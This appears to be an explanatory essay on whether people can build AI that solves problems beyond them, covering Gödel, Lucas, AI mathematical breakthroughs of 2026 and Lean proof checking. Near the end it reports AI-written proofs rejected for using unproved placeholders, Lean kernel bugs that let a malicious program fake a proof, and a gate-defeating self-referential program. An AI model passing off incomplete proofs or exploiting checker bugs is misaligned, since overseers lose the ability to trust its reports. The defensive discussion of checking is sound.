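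In the lecture, though, Gödel was talking about mathematics. He had argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" (quoted in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, 2019), or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody can ever solve, or both. If there are such problems, he thought, mathematics can't be purely a human creation, because people would know everything about what they had created.

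In *O pewnych zasadnicznych twierdzeniach*, the Polish translation of the lecture, Gödel goes on to raise the obvious objection that people build machines and yet can't predict everything those machines will do. He calls this a very poor objection, but he doesn't dispute that machines can be unpredictable. He answers that people don't create machines from nothing. They "build them out of some given material", in the English text that Stratakis-Allen quotes in *Kurt Gödel and the Philosophy of Mathematics*. If people make mathematics in the same way, then its material exists independently of them, which is what Gödel wanted to show.

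Gödel exempted machines from his own remark, so it doesn't support the idea that builders know all about what they build. The builder of the factoring program didn't choose the facts of arithmetic it depends on, such as which two primes divide the 30-digit number. This answers a possible objection that a program, unlike a machine made of steel or copper, consists only of instructions, all written by its builder.

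Later in the lecture, Gödel allows that people might not know everything about something they created freely, because they are unclear about what they created or because the calculations are too complicated. He thinks this ignorance should disappear in principle once they are clear about what they made, though perhaps not in practice. He thus accepts a difference between what people could work out with unlimited time and what they can work out in a working life, which the delegation argument tends to blur.

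Gödel comes closer to Alexander's subject in one of the lecture's footnotes, where he considers a mechanism that does the mathematical thinking of a human mind. He says people might come to understand its physical workings completely, but human reason could not see that it must always give correct results, or even consistent ones. They would then be in the same position as the builder of the set theory program, who has the whole code but no proof that its output is true.

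### Lucas's argument that people can always do one better

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) uses Gödel's work to argue that for any machine, a person can find a truth that the machine can't produce.

Suppose a machine derives theorems of arithmetic by fixed rules and never contradicts itself. Gödel's method yields a formula that amounts to "these rules do not prove this formula". If the machine proved this formula, the formula would be false, and a sound machine doesn't prove falsehoods. So the machine can't prove it, which makes it true. A person who follows this reasoning can see that the formula is true.

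An engineer can add the formula to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine then has a Gödel formula of its own. This is true even if the machine adds such formulas automatically and without end. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and Lucas then points to something it can't do.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that people are smarter than machines. Lucas wants to show only that minds aren't machines. He calls the question that machines can't answer "niggling" and accepts that they may do better than people in nearly all other respects. A machine that fails on one formula can still solve many problems that its builder can't.

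But Gödel proved that the formula is true *if* the machine's rules are consistent, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that its rules are consistent, and Lucas admits that "there is no absolute proof of this".

Lucas replies that the machine is supposed to be a model of a human mind, so it is consistent if people are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that people do contradict themselves, but they withdraw one of the statements when they notice. An inconsistent system would assert both, along with every other statement. He thinks this difference makes it reasonable for people to assume that they are consistent.

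Perhaps it does, but the reply covers at most machines that copy human minds. A trained model with 10¹¹ weights is not such a copy, and people's confidence in their own reasoning is no evidence about whether the model's rules are consistent. Like Alexander's designer, Lucas needs an assurance about what the machine will assert, and having its code doesn't provide one.

Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, says that Lucas's and Gödel's arguments are both open to several criticisms. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a passage that Stratakis-Allen quotes, Gödel says that a finite rule might produce every axiom people find evident. If so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that it does, though experience might give them good evidence.

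Lucas also considered Turing's suggestion that a complex enough machine might begin to have ideas of its own. He would call something people built a mind, not a machine, if they couldn't predict it even in principle and it answered the Gödel question correctly. So even Lucas left open the possibility that people could build something with all the powers of a human mind.

### Can a test recognise a better program?

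A designer who can't prove that a new program is better might settle for testing it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic test, or gate, that decides whether a new version of a program should replace the old one. They prove that no gate that always returns an answer can accept every real improvement and nothing else across all possible programs, and they have checked the proof in Lean.

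For the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The old program scores 0. Given any gate, someone can write a new program that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on the new program itself, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

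| The gate's verdict | What the new program prints | Its score | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

An easier task is to find just one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if it must still be right at least two times in three. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, although a clerk who followed fixed rules would do no better than a computer.

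The limit is on what an automatic test can guarantee, and it doesn't prevent a program from improving itself or designing a better one. The troublesome program isn't clever, since it only runs the gate and prints a 0 or a 1.

A gate can easily achieve either half of the guarantee alone, avoiding every bad update by rejecting everything or keeping every good one by accepting everything. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code on this principle. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones.

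Engineers usually proceed without proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews language-model systems that modify themselves and finds that they evaluate changes using statistical estimates or scores on outside benchmarks.

Moser and colleagues restore the full guarantee by limiting the gate to a fixed number of proposals and a fixed running time for each. The gate can then try them all and return one that scores better than the old program within the time limit, if there is one. The troublesome program no longer causes a problem, because it has to run the whole gate before it prints anything. That takes longer than the time allowed for one program, so the program scores 0.

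However, the guarantee now covers only what a program does within the time limit. Suppose the first program can solve all ten of a set of tasks, but none within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another of the slow ones. This raises the measured score by one, so the gate accepts the update. After five updates, the program solves five tasks within the limit but can no longer solve the other five, however long it runs.

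Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They don't know how quickly losses could build up if the program making the proposals adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

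## What have people built that solves problems they could not solve?

Samuel found out that his checkers program could beat him when he played it. Nobody had proved in advance that it would. The builders of later game programs also learned from the results how good their programs were.

| Program | Result | How well its builders played |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997 | Murray Campbell was a strong amateur. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who helped the team, ranked well below Kasparov |
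| AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016 | Aja Huang was a strong amateur |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses in December 2017 | Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had reached master strength at chess as a boy |

Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly, and he had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. AlphaZero showed a clearer lead over people because it beat Stockfish, which already played better than any person. Critics said the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match of 1,000 games that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

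The builders could not plausibly have played as well within a lifetime. With a week for each move, Campbell would have blundered less, but he would still have had to judge positions himself, and Kasparov judged them better. Years of study would have helped, though most people who study chess or Go from childhood never play nearly as well as a world champion. With unlimited time, the builders could have carried out their programs' steps by hand, which for Deep Blue would have taken 1,100 years a move.

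These programs were doing something that people also do. Mathematics provides a harder test, because it has problems that no one had been able to solve. In September 2026 an AI system solved one of the most famous of them. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related problems, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

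### Problems that were only laborious

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The problems come from many fields, so probably no single mathematician could match that score. But the people who set the problems knew the answers, so the result doesn't show that an AI can solve problems nobody else can.

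Fermat's Last Theorem is another case where people had already found the answer, since Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a complete proof for the proof checker Lean, which took eleven days. Staff sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. People could quite plausibly have done this themselves given time, since Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a project to do the same job in 2024, with funding for five years.

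Some of the first open problems that AI systems solved were fairly routine. They came from the mathematician Paul Erdős's long list, and critics noticed that one of the solutions was close to earlier human work. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the mathematician Terence Tao compared the system to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without deeply understanding it. The article says later solutions were sometimes more impressive.

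### Navier–Stokes: one step beyond what people had done

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a *singularity*. At a singularity the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years.

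OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a singularity can form. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches out like spaghetti and keeps speeding up, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI describes how its system found the proof:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model that was still in training. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't.
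2. They also set some easier problems. One was the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents found a singularity there in about 50 hours.
3. Staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pick out the most useful ideas from each, and passed these on to the other groups.
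5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Someone reading 400 tokens a minute without stopping would need about 620 years to read them all. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

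OpenAI's staff chose the problem and steered the search, but by their account the agents found the proof. The main idea, however, came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow in layers, adding an endless series of small, rapidly varying corrections. Tao (2026) explains on Mastodon that the slower part of the flow amplifies each correction until it takes over, and then the next one can begin. The method relies on an outside force. Scientific American reports that the official problem includes such a force, but that most experts had left it out because they thought it made no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used this method to produce singularities for a version of the Euler equations, but the forces they needed were not smooth enough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

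OpenAI's agents closed that gap. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had closed it for the Euler equations in August, with AI models doing much of the work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, Bubeck replied that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by a different method, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

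Given time, the Spanish mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might well have solved the problem themselves. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. But other people built the system, and there is no sign that those people were close to a solution. Until recently, they would probably have looked for the wrong answer, since Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed the singularity existed.

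Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result in November, again with heavy use of AI. Their fluid develops a singularity without any outside force. Tao describes their strategy as one that experts had expected might work (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The strategy is to numerically compute a flow that almost solves the equations, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

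### The Riemann hypothesis: a problem from 1859

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) contain information about how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size always stays close to a known estimate.

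In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. In the attempt, it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for at least 41.6 percent. MindStudio, a software company, wrote on its blog that the employee who ran the session was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier.

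On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, with a finite system of numbers in place of the whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero at least 20 times over at every solution, there are at most 50 solutions.

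This doesn't carry over directly to the whole numbers, where "many times over" has no obvious meaning. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the decisive idea was to imitate it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which transfer highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude. He himself guided the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

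His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The report contrasts this work with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each.

Alpöge is a serious number theorist, so someone at the company that built the system was very good at the task. Even so, he writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. That length is a poor guide to how long the problem would have taken him without Claude, because he expects others to simplify the proof massively, and a person might have found a shorter one.

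Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, but they did not expect a proof so soon. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of 2026.

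### Answers that experts did not expect

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. A program can multiply two large matrices by cutting each into four blocks and multiplying the blocks. The school method needs eight block multiplications, so doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Doubling the width then multiplies the work by seven, which is about 2^2.81, so the work for matrices of width n grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

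Lowering the exponent became a famous goal, and over the following decades researchers reduced it to just above 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually, which would make multiplying two matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The method came from an unnamed internal model, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). By the end of the month the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an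 exponent of exactly 9/4 is incompatible with the old conjecture that the exponent is 2.

| Exponent | Doubling the width multiplies the work by |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 8 |
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 7 |
| 2.37 (best before October 2026) | 5.2 |
| 9/4 (OpenAI, 2026) | 4.8 |
| 2 (the value many expected) | 4 |

The second proof is more surprising. Finding a faster method takes one good idea, but showing that the exponent can't go below 9/4 requires ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. A researcher who was sure the answer was 2 could have spent a whole career looking for a method that doesn't exist, and more time would have helped only if they had also changed their mind about what to look for.

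In December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace* of the rotation. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind leaves some such part of its space in place, other than the origin and the whole space. The spaces are infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which physicists use in quantum mechanics. In the 1970s the mathematician Per Enflo found a transformation without an invariant subspace in a more general kind of space, but in 2023 he posted a paper arguing that one always exists in Hilbert spaces.

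Anthropic's paper, signed by Claude, resolves the invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. It is hard to argue that the model was only faster than people, not smarter. Anyone in the field could have written five pages in a day, but specialists had been trying for decades, so they lacked the idea. One of them might have had it the following year, but there is no good way to estimate how likely that was.

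The Jacobian conjecture is that if a transformation written with polynomials passes a certain test, then polynomials can also undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge disproved it in a similar way in July, using Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem while he watched the football World Cup final. He got the problem from another mathematician, Akhil Mathew.

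All of these results are in mathematics. Williams says the skill may not carry over to much else, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might struggle to plan a wedding. Klainerman would add that solving problems is only part of intelligence. But the delegation argument is about solving problems, so these results are a fair test of it.

### One brain or a civilisation

The laboratories' staff didn't invent the layered flows or write most of the mathematics that their models learned from. A defender of the delegation argument can therefore say that the staff are only part of the builder.

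The best-known version of this idea is in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras. He claims that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than itself, and his evidence is that none of the billions of people who have lived has done it. He thinks civilisation does this kind of work. He argues that a person's abilities depend mostly on language, books, tools and other people, and that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Chollet thinks civilisation may eventually produce superhuman AI, but that no such AI could design one more intelligent than itself, any more than a person could.

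The fact that billions of people have lived without building a machine that solves problems they couldn't is weak evidence that nobody can, because nearly all of them lived before computers. The same reasoning in 1900 would have led to the conclusion that nobody could build an aeroplane. The claim was already false for single skills, because Samuel's program played checkers better than he did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He doesn't see why it matters whether the intelligence is an individual, because if a hundred agents pursue a goal coherently, the results for everyone else are the same as if there were only one. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this well, because the 10,000 agents that found it exchanged messages and built on each other's results, more like a research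 community than an isolated mind.

He also uses Go to argue that a machine doesn't always need civilisation's knowledge. Human players learn from other people and from a large record of past games, and even the most talented person, working out the game alone, wouldn't beat a low-ranked professional. AlphaGo started by learning from human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none and within three days became far better than any person. He adds that human civilisation must have taught itself in a similar way, since it had no outside teacher.

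Chollet could reply that Go, unlike most of what civilisation has learned, has exact rules and a clear winner. The results of 2026 don't settle this, because proof checkers give mathematics something like Go's clear winner, and the models had also learned from human writing.

Chollet's other argument is that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method does better than chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems come from worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is as likely as ever to land tails. In a world with patterns, some methods work much more widely than others. One of his examples is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

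(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin lands heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Before any tosses, the estimate is 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 67 percent. Someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time would predict it slightly better, but only at first, and would do badly with a coin with a very different bias. So after a few hundred tosses, a general learning rule can estimate a particular coin's bias more accurately than the person who wrote the rule could.

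The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with more of Chollet's essay than he expected to, including that the few people who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone. But he argues that because humanity has made significant progress in 200,000 years, simulating a larger population of even average people at a faster speed would speed up science. Unlike Chollet, he also thinks scientific progress is accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make others. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computers help physicists.

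If Chollet is right that civilisation is the real builder, an AI could be smarter than every person who worked on it. The delegation argument would then apply only to civilisation as a whole.

### Authors who never met, and builders who are not people

Millions of people wrote the text that a language model learns from. If they all count as its builder, the builder knows far more, but step 2 of the argument, that the program only follows its builder's instructions, becomes harder to defend. For example, someone who published a paper on symmetry groups in 1985 wasn't giving a machine instructions for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

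The authors also never put their knowledge together. One person may know a fact about prime numbers and another a fact about symmetry groups, without anyone noticing that the two facts together prove a theorem. It would be odd to say that the pair could already prove the theorem, at least until they meet and one of them sees the connection. If Claude sees the connection first, it has done part of the work of proving the theorem.

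AI systems now do some of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

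These are short tasks, and people still choose most of what the agents work on. But if the agents' share keeps growing, a defender of the argument will have to decide whether the agents count as part of the builder. If they do, step 6 establishes only that a new program isn't smarter than a group that includes the previous program. Every program in a series could meet that condition, and the last could still be far smarter than any person. If the agents don't count, the defender has to trace their work back to the people who built them, and credit those people even with instructions they never saw or planned. This establishes only that those people could, with unlimited time, carry out the whole series of programs by hand.

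### "Humanity could have solved it"

The defender's last argument is that no AI has outdone humanity, because humanity could have solved all of these problems eventually. For Navier–Stokes this is quite believable, since people had come within a step of the answer. The other solutions also depended on human work. Tao writes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to use the full power of modern research in two large areas of number theory and geometry. Torres reports that another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

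But human mathematicians also depend on earlier work. Wiles used many other people's ideas to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and that doesn't mean they could have proved it themselves.

It is also unclear who "humanity" is. MIRI gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design for an air conditioner. They couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Humanity did go on to invent air conditioning, but its inventors lived centuries later and knew things no one knew in 1517. Similarly, if people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 without AI, that wouldn't show that anyone could have proved it in 2026. Some of those people may be at school today, and they would have used ideas that don't exist yet.

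The claim can be tested once it has a time limit. Without AI, people did not solve the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years or find the matrix multiplication exponent in the 57 years since Strassen. This comparison is slightly unfair to people, because Claude started with everything they had learned in those 167 years. In a fairer comparison, both sides would have the literature of 2026 and the same deadline. Mathematicians had that literature during the six weeks Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof and the 88 hours OpenAI's agents spent on Navier–Stokes.

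Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, may have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis first. On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. If someone can repair the draft, it will be excellent evidence that humanity could have proved the hypothesis, but not that the people who built Claude could have.

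## Could people always at least check and understand the answer?

A defender of the delegation argument can drop the claim that the builder could have found the answer, and claim only that the builder could always follow it once the machine has found it. People often can't solve a crossword clue but see that the answer fits as soon as someone tells them. If everything an AI finds is like this, the AI may reach answers first, but its builder can always catch up by learning them from it.

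Following an answer can mean checking it or understanding it. For example, someone who is given the combination to a safe can check it by trying it, without knowing anything about locks.

### Deutsch: people can understand whatever has an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, claims that people could understand anything an AI could. He calls people universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand any explanation. He divides the argument into hardware and software in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*.

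Deutsch says that the brain's hardware can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch accepts that some limits would remain. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and he says that people could not solve many cases of it even if they had as long as the age of the universe.

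On software, Deutsch asks whether some concepts might remain beyond people's understanding however much speed and memory they add. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that they might, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch's first reply is that if understanding a concept requires a special part of the brain, that part works by exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial part that computed the same signals would do the same job. His second reply, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* and reproduced in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, is that saying only superhuman minds could explain something is the same as saying that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

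The second reply assumes too much. If a superhuman mind could explain something, then it has an explanation, and people's inability to grasp it doesn't make the thing supernatural. Electrons, for example, aren't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't grasp them.

Patel presses Deutsch on differences between people. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asks whether they could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, what they lack is software. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to badly enough to learn it.

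On this view, a builder "could understand" an AI's answer if they could do so after enough learning and, perhaps, with an enlarged brain. A commenter on the passages from Deutsch's book points out that this does little for the builder as they are now. In kindergarten, the commenter could have learned each symbol manipulation in elementary logic, but would have had no idea what any of it was for. A future self with an enlarged brain might understand anything and still be unable to explain it to the present self.

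### McGinn: some answers may be closed to human minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He thinks human minds are closed to the theory that explains how brains produce consciousness.

McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, and that people can look for it either by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows them their conscious states, but not how those states depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals physical properties, but none found so far seems to bring an explanation any closer. He argues that if people form all their concepts of consciousness and the brain in these two ways, they will never form the concept they need to understand this property.

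McGinn says that being cleverer in the ordinary sense would not help, because descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be just as stuck if they formed concepts as people do now. But he allows that a different kind of mind might succeed, perhaps one that thought about brains and consciousness as people think about numbers. If people built such a mind, they could copy out its theory without ever understanding it.

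Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with feeling that one grasps it. Physicists predict the behaviour of particles accurately with quantum mechanics, though perhaps nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. People might likewise state, test and use a theory of consciousness and still find it bizarre. This criticism seems right, since McGinn's argument relies heavily on how baffling the problem feels. It doesn't show that people can reach every true theory, and Vlerick and Boudry don't say that it does.

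An explanation of consciousness that people could learn and test would refute McGinn's main example. Deutsch's view is harder to refute, because a counterexample would be a thought that no person can think, so nobody could produce one. An AI could make the dispute a little easier to test. If a machine's theory kept making correct predictions, but generations of able people failed to learn it even with the machine's help, that would be good evidence that some theories are beyond human understanding, although Deutsch could always reply that people need more time. If people regularly came to understand what machines had found, that would support his view, at least for those findings.

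### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians have argued about checking proofs without understanding them since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to more than 1,800 cases, which a computer took over a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment, since no mathematician could survey the whole proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the controversy over such proofs as a shift of trust from human reading to machine checking.

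Some people also doubted the human part of the proof. According to a well-known story, at a lecture on it at Berkeley, listeners over forty didn't trust the computer, while those under forty didn't trust 700 pages of calculation by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that Coq, a general proof checker, could verify from beginning to end. People then had to trust Coq instead of programs written for this one theorem.

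Lean, which checked many of the AI proofs of 2026, works in a similar way:

1. Somebody states the theorem in Lean's language, using exact definitions.
2. A person or a program writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If a single step fails, it rejects the proof.

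The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody needs to trust the author or know how the author found it. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), about the shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces, comes with 1,945,081 lines of Lean and says that reading them all is neither a realistic nor a meaningful condition for accepting the result. Reading the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis would take one person 16 years at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day.

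### What is left to trust

The kernel can have bugs. Lean's July release notes (2026) describe one that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, including false ones. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and the person who discovered the first bug showed that a single fake proof could exploit both. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, reports that the kernel passed an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for changing whole numbers. The polemic concludes that most flaws will go undetected. That seems too strong, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a bug that requires a contrived program, and a second checker makes an accident even less likely. Still, a Lean check is not infallible. This fits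 Deutsch's view, in nav.al's *Deutsch Files III*, that proof is not on a different level from the rest of human knowledge.

People also have to trust that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 using the natural numbers gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this can prove a theorem about the wrong quantity. A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description, like "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square". This happened in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), where an AI system wrote the Lean under a mathematician's direction. A definition had lost its intended meaning, which made a key statement trivially true. The code still compiled, and a human reader caught the mistake.

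A proof can also fail in a cruder way, by using Lean's placeholder for assuming a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model for this reason. An automatic search easily finds these placeholders, but only a reader who knows the subject can tell whether a definition means what it should.

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's conditions for accepting a major Lean proof. The statement must match a trusted version, the code must build cleanly, the theorem proved must be exactly the one in question, and an independent checker must accept the proof. Lean's manual describes a tool for checking proofs whose author may be hostile, such as an "unaligned AI". People write the statement themselves, the tool builds the proof in a sealed environment, and the checking happens outside it, where the proof's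 author can't interfere.

In mathematics, there is a good case that people can at least check the answer. The builder can't check every step of a proof personally, but can read the statement being proved, which is often short, and use a program much simpler than the AI to check the steps.

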